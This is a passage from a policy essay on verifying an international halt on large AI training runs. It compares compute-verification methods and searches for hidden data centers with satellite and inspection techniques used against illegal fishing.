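4. Inspectors choose some pairs of neighboring saved copies, repeat the training between them and see whether they arrive close to the later copy.
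5. If the transcript holds up, they read off the total FLOP and compare it with the limit.

The method relies on a set of parameters being an almost unique product of the data and settings used to train it, so an owner would struggle to invent an innocent run that ends in the same parameters. To protect secrets, the owner at first hands over only hashes of the transcript. The real data go into a small "trusted cluster" of computers that both sides have vetted and cut off from the outside world, and inspectors learn only whether the checks succeeded.

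Shavit also calculates how many chips inspectors would have to visit. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a 90 percent chance of catching a run within a month of its end requires roughly

chips inspected per year ≈ 2.4 × all chips ÷ chips needed to finish the run in a year

Shavit's example, with ten million chips each three times as fast as an H100 and a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, would need about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. Under the draft treaty's lower ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, 32 H100s at full speed could complete a run at the threshold in a year, so a world stock of 20 million H100s would need about 1.5 million inspections a year and 1,500 inspectors. Even then, the guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold,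 because a snapshot from the legal part of a run doesn't prove a violation.

The overhead comes from the pauses, the repeated training and the storage, since each saved copy of a large model may take up terabytes. Shavit gives no measured total but notes that companies would accept an overhead of 1 percent far more readily than 20 percent.

Forged transcripts are the main unsolved problem. Researchers had already fooled an earlier version of the re-running test, and a cheating owner knows the true transcript, which makes forgery easier. Shavit suggests making owners submit hashes of the data and settings before a run begins, when nobody can know which parameters will result. Owners would also have to start every run from random numbers that inspectors can regenerate, which would prevent owners from presenting one long run as several short ones. Submitting hashes in advance doesn't work when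 a model produces its own training data during the run. Many chips also do unrelated work such as climate modeling, and Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell these jobs apart from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee wouldn't cover them.

### The methods proposed since

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of known data centers into two tasks, confirming that the declared work is what the owner says it is and confirming that it accounts for everything the chips did. It describes six largely independent "layers" of evidence, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself: security features inside chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three, which depend on people, could start soonest.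 Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research on them has advanced substantially.

The analysis covers training runs that use thousands of chips for several months. A strict halt would also have to catch smaller and shorter runs, which is harder.

| Method | What goes in | What the verifier learns | What stays secret | Overhead | State in late 2026 |
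|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running a random sample | Hashes of all jobs, and full data for a few | Whether those few jobs were as declared | Models and data, if the checking computers don't leak | Target below 10% of hardware cost, ideally below 1% | Designs and partial tests |
| Power meters | Electricity use and temperature | Roughly how hard the chips worked | The content of the work | Low for the meters; more for interpreting them | Meters exist; matching readings to jobs is unsolved |
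| Limits on links | Control of cables and traffic speed | That servers can't exchange much data | Models and data | Small for text, larger for video | Equipment exists; effect on newer training methods is uncertain |
| Taps at the boundary | Everything that enters or leaves | Whether later records match the real traffic | The traffic itself, until sampled | Cheap devices, heavy storage | Published design |
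| Cryptographic proofs | Hashed model, inputs and outputs | That this model produced this output | The model's parameters | More than a million times the original work in small tests | Practical only for very sparse samples |

### Re-running a random sample

Cankaya's MIRI working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, applies partial re-running to every kind of job, including inference. Monitoring devices record the inputs and outputs of each job and give the inspectors only hashes of them. The inspectors later choose some jobs at random. The owner loads the full records of those jobs into sealed computers, which repeat the work and release an answer in a format agreed beforehand. The owner has to store the records of every job, because any of them might be chosen.

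A small sample goes a long way. Suppose a forbidden run appears in the log as 1,000 segments and each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of a check. The chance that inspectors check at least one is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 percent

On average they would repeat only five segments. But the result assumes that the log is complete, that the owner can't predict the selection, and that a check recognizes the violation when it lands on one. The chance of detection falls as these assumptions fail:

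| Situation | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 segments in the log, and every check works | 99.3% |
| Each check has a 50% chance of recognizing the violation | 91.8% |
| Each check has a 10% chance of recognizing it | 39% |
| Only 100 of the segments in the log, and every check works | 39% |
| No part of the run in the log | 0% |

The middle rows also assume that the checks fail independently. If a forger finds a weakness they all share, five checks are no better than one. The last row matches the Soviet case, where sampling the whaling returns could not have revealed a humpback that nobody had entered. Australia's analysts could rely on reviewing a tenth of the hauls because the cameras filmed all of them.

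False alarms are another difficulty. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of jobs a day, so even an error rate of one in a million would produce false alarms daily. A cosmic ray, for example, can flip a bit and make an honest record fail a check. Cankaya therefore wants long testing beforehand to learn what ordinary faults look like, and an agreed series of deeper disclosures that ends with a finding of error or malice.

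### Power meters and limits on links

A power meter outside the chips is harder to falsify than the chips' own reports of how busy they are. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors use such sensors to estimate the total work and check whether the declared jobs add up to it. The accounting has to be very accurate at a large site. If 1 percent of the computing in a data center with 100,000 H100s remained unexplained, it would equal the output of 1,000 chips, enough for a forbidden run. Inference also tends to leave more than half of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, because the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so even an honest site has a lot of unused capacity to explain.

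Power use is an even weaker guide to the type of work. In 2026, one experimenter had Anthropic's Claude Fable write a training program whose power draw traced the outline of a reclining man while the network being trained kept learning normally.

Limits on network speed don't require inspectors to interpret anything. Chips in a training run exchange data at enormous rates, while a rack of chips answering text questions may send and receive only a few megabytes a second. Scher and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that outside network equipment could enforce a speed limit between those two rates. In more recent versions of the proposal, inspectors would remove the fast internal network and cap the speed of the remaining one. Ordinary training needs an exchange every few seconds, but at 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update of a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours, even with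 a single byte for each parameter.

Newer training methods compress the updates and send them less often. Developers have used one to train a 72-billion-parameter model across 20 groups of chips, with updates 146 times smaller than normal and exchanged every 30 steps. With this method, the same cap would slow the training of a trillion-parameter model about tenfold, assuming 10 seconds a step. But a run at the draft treaty's ceiling would more likely train a model of around 90 billion parameters. Each five minutes of computing would then be followed by an exchange of about four minutes, so training would take less than twice as long. Nobody knows how well these methods work with thousands of groups of chips. Still, the cap clearly gives less protection against the smaller runs that a strict halt would forbid, and a tighter cap would interfere with lawful services that handle video.

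Inspectors could strengthen the cap by regularly wiping each rack's memory and reloading only approved models, so that a secret training run would keep losing its progress. In a first test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, a verified wipe of a rack took about 24 hours and appears to have left more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched. Keeping long-term storage out of the racks might reduce the time to less than an hour.

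### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Random re-running needs a complete log, and verifiers can't rely on the owner to guarantee it. In 2025 Harack and colleagues proposed "digital perimeters", which would keep a record of a cluster's data traffic that nobody could change later. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would sit where a whole data center's cables meet the outside world.

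Their device calculates a hash of all the data passing in either direction and sends only the hashes to the inspectorate. An optical splitter gives the owner a copy of that transmission, so the owner can confirm that it contains nothing else. To block hidden messages, the device also evens out the timing of the data packets and overwrites unused parts of their address labels with random numbers, which the two sides generate together so that neither controls them. When inspectors later ask for a piece of traffic, the owner must produce data that match the hash.

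Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, mostly from inexpensive parts. The owner's storage would cost more. Chat services often send each token separately with about 200 bytes of packaging, and a company that did this for a trillion tokens a day would have to store about 200 terabytes of records daily.

The design assumes that guards and sensors around the building would detect any other route for data to leave, such as a hidden radio. A tap at the boundary would also miss traffic between the chips inside, so an operator could finish a forbidden run within the building. The resulting model would be hard to export, and re-running might reveal that its answers didn't come from a declared model. That would limit the damage, but a halt is meant to prevent the run itself. Cankaya and colleagues plan further taps on the internal network to capture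 the numbers that chips exchange during training.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let an owner show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model's parameters. Inspectors would not need the data or a trusted computer on which to repeat the work. Shavit considered such methods too inefficient for large training runs, and Cankaya would use them only once they improve.

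In small tests in 2026, proving a single output token still took over a million times as long as generating it. Random sampling would help, because a data center that devoted 0.1 percent of its capacity to proofs could still prove one token in a billion. Some specialists object that each proof must also cover all the preceding text, which could multiply the computation required by another 10,000. The reply is that the owner could record hashes of the intermediate results and then prove only one step.

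Even if the reply is right, a cheat facing such a sparse sample could expect to get away with about a billion false steps. If each carried 30 kilobytes of intermediate results, they would add up to 30 terabytes, enough for 30 copies of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Proofs would have to take far less computation before they could replace re-running.

### Is there still a line between training and use?

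All these methods assume that inspectors can distinguish training from inference from the records. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, makes this harder. A model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts can take most of the computation, and on the chip this is ordinary inference. An operator could in principle generate the attempts openly on registered chips and adjust the parameters on a much smaller hidden group. Some skeptics expect the distinction between training and inference to disappear as companies build more learning into everyday use.

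One answer is to let registered chips run only models on an approved list, each identified by its hash. Any change to a model changes its hash, so an operator who brought an updated version back to the registered chips would fail a re-running check. Another, proposed by Reuter and colleagues in 2026, is to limit how much data and computing may go into any one output. A million tokens of text fit into about 2 megabytes. Training on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much input, and an operator who divided it into small jobs would have to transfer the partly trained model from one job to the next. For a large current model, that means moving 10 to 20 terabytes, which would be very easy to spot next to a few megabytes of text.

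These answers look fairly strong for a strict halt, because approved models would seldom change. They are weaker if companies may keep training below the ceiling and release new versions every few weeks, since inspectors would then have to trace the history of each one. Someone could also use an approved model to write training material for a hidden site, and inspectors could not detect this from its individual answers. The treaty should at least count the computing spent on generating attempts toward a run's total. The draft's broad definition of a training run arguably covers this already, but an operator would certainly dispute it.

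The other disagreement is about whether inspectors can repeat a job exactly. Chips round off their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different answer, and one changed token alters everything the model writes after it. Shavit expected repeated runs to diverge and allowed for a small difference, but any tolerance gives a forger some freedom. Since then, developers have written software that fixes the order of the calculations. The AI company Thinking Machines says this slows the work by about 5 percent, and DeepSeek reports very little slowdown, so exact repetition now seems feasible on a single type of chip.

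A mixed fleet of chips is harder to check. The inspectorate would need examples of each generation of chip from each maker, or would have to rewrite the owner's software to run on its own machines, which might make each check ten times as expensive. The inspectorate can afford this if it checks only a small sample.

Agreeing on who supplies the checking computers may be more difficult. The owner could rig its own machines to approve a forged record, and the inspectors' machines might leak the owner's secrets. Physical isolation might limit a leak to about a kilobit a second. At that rate, leaking a trillion-parameter model would take 250 years, but leaking a page of notes on a new training method would take half a minute. Cankaya proposes repeating each check on several machines from different suppliers and releasing only the agreed answer. This makes rigging harder, but it may not satisfy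 a company whose main secret is short enough to leak quickly.

### Switching chips off

If all these methods fail, the authorities can still cut the power, and the result is easy to verify. A thousand H100s draw about a megawatt, which would stand out at a site that should be using almost nothing, so inspectors could confirm a shutdown with a power meter even if its readings don't distinguish training from inference. They would also have to seal the switches and check for generators and batteries.

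Shutting down all AI chips would hurt everyone who uses the services they provide, so it would be a last resort. A milder option would be to disconnect the servers from one another. A server with eight H100s would need about ten years to perform 10²⁴ operations on its own, but its 640 gigabytes of memory is enough to run many existing models. Each server would still need a connection to its users, with bandwidth capped low enough to stop the servers from training together.

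Fisheries regulators escalate in a similar way. In British Columbia, crews whose logbooks fail an audit may have to pay for a review of all their footage or for an observer on board. If an owner's records failed a check, an AI inspectorate could re-run a larger share of the owner's jobs at the owner's expense, and disconnect the chips if the records still didn't match. Owners would then have a strong reason to make their records easy to check.

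## Searching for unregistered data centers

The inspectorate can re-run jobs, tap cables or cut the power only at sites it knows about. If an operator never registered its chips, inspectors have no logs to sample and no tracker whose loss of signal would alert them. Fisheries researchers have faced the same problem with large fleets that never appear in public tracking data. They have become good at finding these ships, but proving that one was breaking a rule has been harder.

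### Ships that broadcast nothing

Finding such a ship takes a signal that the crew doesn't control. Radar satellites send pulses to the sea surface and record the echoes, by day or night and through cloud. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, analyzed images that Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites took from 2017 to 2021. The images cover just over 15 percent of the ocean, mostly near coasts, where more than three-quarters of industrial activity at sea takes place. The work had four steps:

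1. Software flagged every spot much brighter than the water around it. A pixel of brightness *x* counted as a possible ship if *x* > μ + *n*σ, where μ is the average brightness of the surrounding sea, σ is its standard deviation, and *n* is a cutoff between 14 and 24 that the researchers tuned for each satellite and period.
2. A neural network discarded false echoes and estimated the length of each ship.
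3. The researchers compared the ships with 53 billion AIS positions. A satellite rarely passes overhead at the moment of a broadcast, so they calculated where each broadcasting ship probably was when the satellite took the image, and paired it with the likeliest echo.
4. A second network sorted the ships into fishing and other vessels, using their length and surroundings, such as water depth and distance from port. It was right about 90 percent of the time.

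Between 72 and 76 percent of the industrial fishing vessels matched no public broadcast, compared with 21 to 30 percent of other ships. In AIS data alone, Europe and Asia appear to have similar amounts of fishing, but radar shows that 70 percent of fishing vessels are in Asia. A coast guard that planned patrols from the broadcasts would have looked in the wrong places, and so could an inspectorate that planned its search for data centers from its own register.

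To measure how many ships the radar missed, the researchers checked how many of the vessels that had broadcast within two minutes of an image also appeared in it. The radar detected more than 95 percent of ships over 50 meters long and about 80 percent of those between 25 and 50 meters. The detection rate drops steeply below 25 meters, and the method misses most boats under 15 meters. False alarms were rarer than misses. In nearly empty waters, the software made 5.4 detections per 10,000 square kilometers. If all of those were false, about 2 percent of the study's total detections would be false. The true number of untracked vessels is therefore probably higher than the study's count.

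Radar works best on large ships, which are a small part of the world's fishing fleet. Le Billon and colleagues put the total at about 3.5 million vessels, only 64,000 of them longer than 24 meters. These ships take a disproportionate share of the catch, so a fisheries regulator can do a lot of good by finding only them.

"Untracked" means only that no public AIS record matches the ship. The ship may be exempt from carrying AIS, its signal may not have reached a satellite, or a government may restrict the data from its shore stations. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2024) attributed only 11 to 16 percent of the activity hidden by AIS gaps in that region to crews who had switched off AIS on purpose. The share of untracked vessels varies widely by region. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*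 (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) estimated that ships without AIS did about 35 percent of open-ocean longline fishing north of Madagascar but 10 percent near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

### The fleet in North Korean waters

In one case, researchers could go further and call the ships illegal. *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) combined four kinds of satellite data, each of which misses something that another detects.

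| Data | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AIS | A ship's identity and track | Ships that don't broadcast, which were most of this fleet |
| Radar | Large metal ships, even through cloud | Small wooden boats; coverage is irregular |
| Night-light sensor | Boats that fish with bright lamps, every night | Unlit ships, and everything under cloud |
| High-resolution photographs | The type of ship and how it is fishing | Everything under cloud |

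Most of the foreign ships were pair trawlers, which tow one net between two vessels and so keep a distinctive formation. Park and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize the formation in 22 days of photographs. They then had another satellite take sharper images of the same ships, and used radar to check the ships' number and size. They counted at least 796 pair trawlers in 2017. The night-light sensor found at least 108 more ships, which lure squid with as many as 700 bulbs each, bringing the total to just over 900. In 2018 the total was a little over 700. A minority of the ships broadcast AIS, and their tracks led back to Chinese ports.

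On one night in October 2017, a search with either radar or the night-light sensor alone would have missed a whole fleet. Radar detected the trawlers but none of the small North Korean squid boats, which the night-light sensor picked up two hours later without detecting any of the trawlers.

Park and colleagues also checked their results against independent South Korean Coast Guard records of Chinese ships crossing into and out of North Korean waters. The satellites accounted for 70 percent of the fishing days that those crossings implied in 2017 and 91 percent in 2018. Clouds and incomplete coverage probably explain most of the shortfall.

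The legal conclusion rested on UN sanctions, which from September 2017 barred North Korea from selling fishing rights. Ships with permission to fish there were violating the sanctions, and ships without it were breaking Chinese and North Korean law, so the fishing was illegal whoever owned the ships. A registration requirement would have the same effect in a halt, because an undeclared group of chips above the limit would be a violation whatever it was computing.

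Finding the fleet did not quickly stop it. Park's *No longer a secret* reports that dark fishing continued at a similar level in 2019 and fell sharply in 2020, perhaps because of both the pandemic and closer monitoring. The pandemic looks like the larger cause. Paolo and colleagues found an even denser untracked fleet off North Korea's other coast, and activity there abruptly dropped by 85 percent when the country closed its borders.

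### Two studies of protected areas

In July 2025 the journal *Science* published two studies, based on the same kind of radar data, whose results seem to contradict each other. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) detected industrial fishing in 47 percent of the world's coastal protected areas. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (Raynor, Orofino and colleagues, 2025) found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometers in those areas, a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters.

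Most of the difference comes from which areas they studied. Raynor and colleagues chose areas where the law bans industrial fishing, and based their radar estimate on 455 of them. Seguin and colleagues covered 6,021 areas, many of which allow it, as Raynor points out in *We tracked illegal fishing in marine protected areas* (Raynor, 2025). A trawler in one of those may be fishing legally. The studies also classified protection differently. According to Beckwith's *Two studies reveal global patterns of industrial fishing across marine protected areas*, Raynor's group used a scheme that assesses an area's regulations and management, while Seguin's used the International Union for Conservation of Nature's management categories. An area can be in the strictest of those categories because it aims to exclude fishing, even if its rules don't.

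They also measured different things. Seguin and colleagues counted areas with any fishing vessel, and by that measure the strictly protected areas look much worse. UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing* reports that 25 percent of them had no vessel detections in five years, so three-quarters had at least one. The share with no detections rose to 42 percent in a larger sample of 638 areas. The university treats this as further good news, but the added areas had fewer satellite images and so fewer chances of a detection.

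Average density is the right measure for a fish stock, but verifying a halt requires finding out whether any unregistered data centers exist, because a single hidden site can be enough to break the halt.

Neither study can show that the bans keep fishing vessels out. Governments may have protected places where few crews wanted to fish, and Seguin and colleagues found that an area's size and remoteness predicted fishing better than its category did. Raynor's group acknowledges the same possibility. Raynor's best evidence of deterrence comes from Cocos Island, off Costa Rica, where signs of illegal fishing fell substantially after the authorities introduced satellite and radar tracking, but this is a single before-and-after comparison. Inspectors who searched a country and found no hidden data centers would likewise have to consider whether anyone had a reason to build one there.

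### How visible data centers are at each size

Researchers at Epoch AI already search for data centers by combining satellite images with building permits and company documents. By November 2026, they had also published a study of Huawei's Horinger data center in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that large data centers are easy to find because their chips produce so much heat that they need chillers too big to hide. According to the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use, Epoch AI had located facilities containing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

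That figure understates what a determined search could find, because Epoch AI was looking only for very large sites. But most of those sites' owners had no reason to hide them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news reports or existing databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing.

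Koopmanschap and Barten examine what happens as sites get smaller:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | What else looks like it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Long, box-shaped air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 29 days |
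| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-meter container | A large share of commercial buildings | 10 months |

A site with 10,000 H100s stands out because it needs a lot of cooling for a building of only about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the kind of cooling equipment found on 3 percent of American commercial buildings. A US government survey counted about 5.9 million commercial buildings in 2018, so inspectors would have well over 100,000 candidates in the United States alone. At 100 H100s, the cooling units are similar to those on 43 percent of commercial buildings, so looking at the outside is pointless.

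Satellite images may also fail to show what a building is, whatever its size. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and warn that data centers and industrial buildings may look alike in the images. Infrared images could help, since a data center that runs constantly stays at nearly the same temperature day and night. But a search would still produce only a list of places to visit, as radar produces a list of ships to identify.

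The best test of satellite detection so far is a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 megawatts as the point where satellite detection starts to fail, and the reasoning about cooling equipment supports that threshold.

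But four sites are too few to establish a failure rate. A classifier that could find 40 percent of small sites would miss all four about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). The paper also doesn't give the number of larger sites, all of which were detected. If there were 30, the true detection rate above 10 megawatts could plausibly be as low as 90 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this one piece of open research. They add that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may already be able to find them.

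### Power records and purchases

Electricity records offer an independent check, because a data center uses nearly the same amount of power day and night while most commercial buildings don't. The difficulty is again that many lawful sites look the same. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could visit all of those, but they would also have to rule out smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. At 1 megawatt the number of data centers is between 1,325 and 30,000, and cold-storage warehouses and large hotels have similar loads. At 100 kilowatts a data center is one of millions of ordinary business customers.

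The inspectorate would need power companies to cooperate, which a cheating government could prevent. A site that generates its own electricity would not appear in their records. Self-powered data centers may also become common for lawful reasons, so the lack of a grid connection would not be suspicious in itself. The chips would still give off the same heat, so Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using power records and satellite images together.

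A second search method adds little against an operator who is trying to hide, because the operator will choose a place that looks ordinary in both kinds of record. If two methods each find half of the hidden sites, together they would find three-quarters if they were independent, but fewer if they miss many of the same sites. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions could confirm a suspicion, especially about an underground site, but they have to be placed nearby, so they can't be used to search a whole country.

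Purchases can reveal a site before it starts running. Baker and colleagues note that data centers contain many specialized components besides the chips, and suggest using suppliers' public statements and private records. An inspectorate could ask the makers of chillers, transformers and network switches for their customer lists and compare these with the register. The chips for a 1,000-H100 site would cost around $30 million at 2025 prices, and a buyer with no declared data center would find that payment hard to explain. As with cooling, the method works less well for smaller sites, because an order for a few air conditioners attracts no attention.

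An owner could also hide chips inside a registered data center, where heavy cooling and power use are expected. For this case, Baker and colleagues would borrow a procedure from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare a facility's design documents with the actual building. The comparison would reveal undeclared rooms, and it works best if inspectors see the building before the owner fills it with equipment.

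### Staff, interviews and whistleblowers

Human sources can reveal a data center that looks like an ordinary building from outside. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include protection for whistleblowers, four include interviews or human intelligence, and two would monitor where AI researchers work. Inspectors could interview the electricians who wired a building, or ask why several engineers left an AI developer at the same time without naming a new employer.

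The number of people who know is critical. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the site in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each person who knows about an unregistered data center has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them does is 87 percent with 200 people, 18 percent with 20, and 5 percent with five. The 1 percent is an assumption, and the inspectorate could raise the real figure with rewards, asylum and a safe way to make contact. Independence is a more doubtful assumption, because an operator would pick loyal staff and a government could threaten all of them at once. Thousands of people must have known about the Soviet Union's illegal whaling, yet it stayed secret for decades.

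Whistleblowers are likely to be most useful at large sites with many employees, where other methods already work fairly well. They would be less reliable at a small site run by a secretive state.

### Whether the search can finish before the run does

A hidden site does the damage as soon as its training run is complete, so inspectors have to find it before then. Suppose they have a 50 percent chance of discovering any given site within a year of the start of its run, spread evenly over the year. The chance that they find it in time is

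1 − 0.5^(length of the run in days ÷ 365)

A run on 1,000 H100s would take 29 days to reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would have a 5 percent chance of finding the site in that time. With 10,000 H100s, the run would take three days and the chance would be about half a percent. With 100 H100s, the chance would be 42 percent, but this generously assumes that inspectors are as likely to find a container as a warehouse surrounded by cooling towers.

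To have a 90 percent chance of stopping the 1,000-chip run, inspectors would have to discover such sites within 13 days on average. None of the methods described here would find a site that resembles a hotel nearly that quickly. Inspectors would gain some time if they noticed the site during construction. The largest data centers take up to two years to build, but 1,000 H100s could go into an existing building.

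A higher ceiling would give inspectors far more time to find an unregistered site. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both set theirs at 10²⁷ FLOP, and a run that size would occupy 100,000 H100s for ten months at a site drawing about 100 megawatts. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that search alone cannot enforce, so their treaty depends on controlling chips before anyone can hide them.

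### What production records can rule out

Koopmanschap and Barten reply that hidden sites can't hold more chips than have been made. A few factories make nearly all of these chips, so production records limit how many could be hidden. They expect that further work would trace much of the capacity without a named owner, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Similarly, Park and colleagues could tell from the South Korean Coast Guard's count of crossings roughly how many ships their satellites had missed.

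Knowing only that a single site has at most a million chips is not very reassuring, because a million H100s working together could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 42 minutes. But a cluster that size would draw roughly a gigawatt, so the records are more useful when combined with the satellites. If inspectors can reliably find sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, an operator would need at least 100 smaller sites to hide a million, each with its own suppliers and staff.

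Inspectors would need very precise records to rule out one small site. A thousand H100s are about 0.005 percent of the 20.2 million in the count, so inspectors would need serial numbers from manufacturers and buyers, not estimates. If no new chips could go missing, the number unaccounted for would only fall as inspectors traced more of them. Inspectors could then focus on the last known buyers of the missing chips instead of searching every building with a chiller.

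Deliberate concealment remains the largest uncertainty. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000, and they say concealment hasn't been studied enough. Their analysis also leaves out consumer graphics cards. They consider the search for hidden chips the part of verification most likely to fail, but they don't conclude that research should concentrate on it, because progress may be easier on the other parts.

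An inspectorate could reduce some of this uncertainty at little cost by testing itself on registered sites, as Paolo and colleagues did with ships whose positions they already knew. It could give its analysts satellite images and power records for a region, withhold the register, and count how many of the registered sites of each size they found. The results would overstate the chance of finding a hidden site, because registered owners aren't trying to hide, but they would draw on hundreds of small sites instead of four.

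## Scheduling inspections

A tracker that has stopped transmitting, an odd power reading or a suspicious satellite image gives inspectors a reason to visit a site, but usually only the visit can establish what is there. Inspectorates won't have enough people to be everywhere, so they have to decide how often to visit, whether to follow a fixed schedule, and how much warning to give. Chile's fisheries service tested the first two in a randomized trial, which is far better evidence than most regulators have.

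### The trial in Chile's fish markets

Chile's September hake ban is hard to enforce at sea. Most of the fish comes from small boats that work at night out of hundreds of scattered villages, and the crews have organized against fishing limits. So the fisheries service, Sernapesca, enforces the ban mainly in the outdoor markets where vendors sell the fish. In September 2015 it let two economists, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, choose at random which markets its officers would visit (*Slippery Fish*, 2022).

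The experiment covered 106 circuits, which are groups of vendors who move together between several markets on fixed days. Sernapesca was to inspect 83 circuits and leave 23 alone. It was to visit 39 of the 83 on a fixed timetable and 44 on changing days. Some visits were also to be more frequent, with 34 of the 83 circuits inspected twice a week and 49 once a week. The officers did not know they were part of an experiment. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

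To find out what vendors were selling, the economists sent 29 mystery shoppers, mostly women between 40 and 50, who looked like ordinary customers. They made about 900 visits to stalls and asked for hake even when none was on display. Sernapesca's officers found hake at only 11 percent of the stalls they inspected, about a third of the rate the shoppers found, so the agency's own records would have greatly understated how many stalls sold it.

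| | Change in stalls displaying fresh hake | Change in stalls selling any hake | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections alone | −17.8 points | −13.0 points | $6.05 |
| Consumer campaign alone | −13.3 | −13.1 | $4.98 |
| Inspections on changing days | | −19.2 | $4.51 |
| Inspections on a fixed timetable | | −6.0 | $13.11 |
| Inspections once a week | | −16.2 | $4.13 |
| Inspections twice a week | | −7.0 | $17.79 |

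These figures are in percentage points and are measured against markets with neither inspections nor a campaign, where sales also fell during the month. Inspections clearly reduced open sales. The effect on sales of any kind was smaller and not statistically significant, so the inspections may have saved few fish.

The difference came from vendors who kept selling hake covertly. Some hid it in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed that it had been caught in August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was also illegal, but officers were much less likely to fine vendors for it. The claim was mostly false, since stalls without freezers were at least as likely as those with freezers to offer "frozen" hake, and many vendors assured the shoppers that it was fresh. The shoppers found neither trick in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometers from an inspected one. In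 inspected areas, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake were using one of the tricks by the end of the month.

Changing the days made a large difference. If the timetable had no effect, a gap at least as large as that between 19.2 and 6.0 points would appear by chance about 4 times in 100 (p = 0.036). The two groups averaged similar numbers of visits per circuit (2.7 and 2.4), so the timing is the most likely explanation. Vendors inspected on a fixed timetable could learn which of their markets the officers visited and sell in the others. The shoppers' records fit this explanation, but that evidence is not randomized because officers chose which market in a circuit to visit.

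The result on frequency is much weaker. Weekly visits looked better than twice-weekly ones, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time (p = 0.28). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak write that frequent inspection backfired, but their data are too weak to show this, since frequent visits could have been anywhere from much worse than weekly ones to somewhat better. Still, circuits in the frequent group showed no sign of selling less, despite receiving about three times as many visits.

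Sernapesca also departed from the plan, visiting only 69 percent of the circuits due for inspection and mistakenly visiting 22 percent of the others. Both errors probably made inspections look less effective than they were.

The consumer campaign did about as well as the inspections. Sernapesca delivered at least 13,000 letters, handed out 80,000 flyers and put up 3,000 posters asking people to respect the ban. Vendors who faced only the campaign did not hide or freeze their fish, since that would not help them sell it to customers who didn't want it. The following year the government expanded the campaign, partly because it expected vendors to find new ways around inspections. Business customers could help enforce a halt a little by refusing to use models without a record of lawful training. But a boycott would not affect a government or company that wanted the model for itself.

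### How inspections teach people to cheat

The economists explain the vendors' behavior with a model in which each visit has two opposite effects. It raises the vendor's estimate of the risk, and it also shows the vendor how officers search. Each day the vendor chooses the best of three options:

- selling nothing, which earns 0
- selling openly, which earns *v* − *ΩE*
- selling secretly, which earns *v* − *ΩE*(1 − *g*) − *c*

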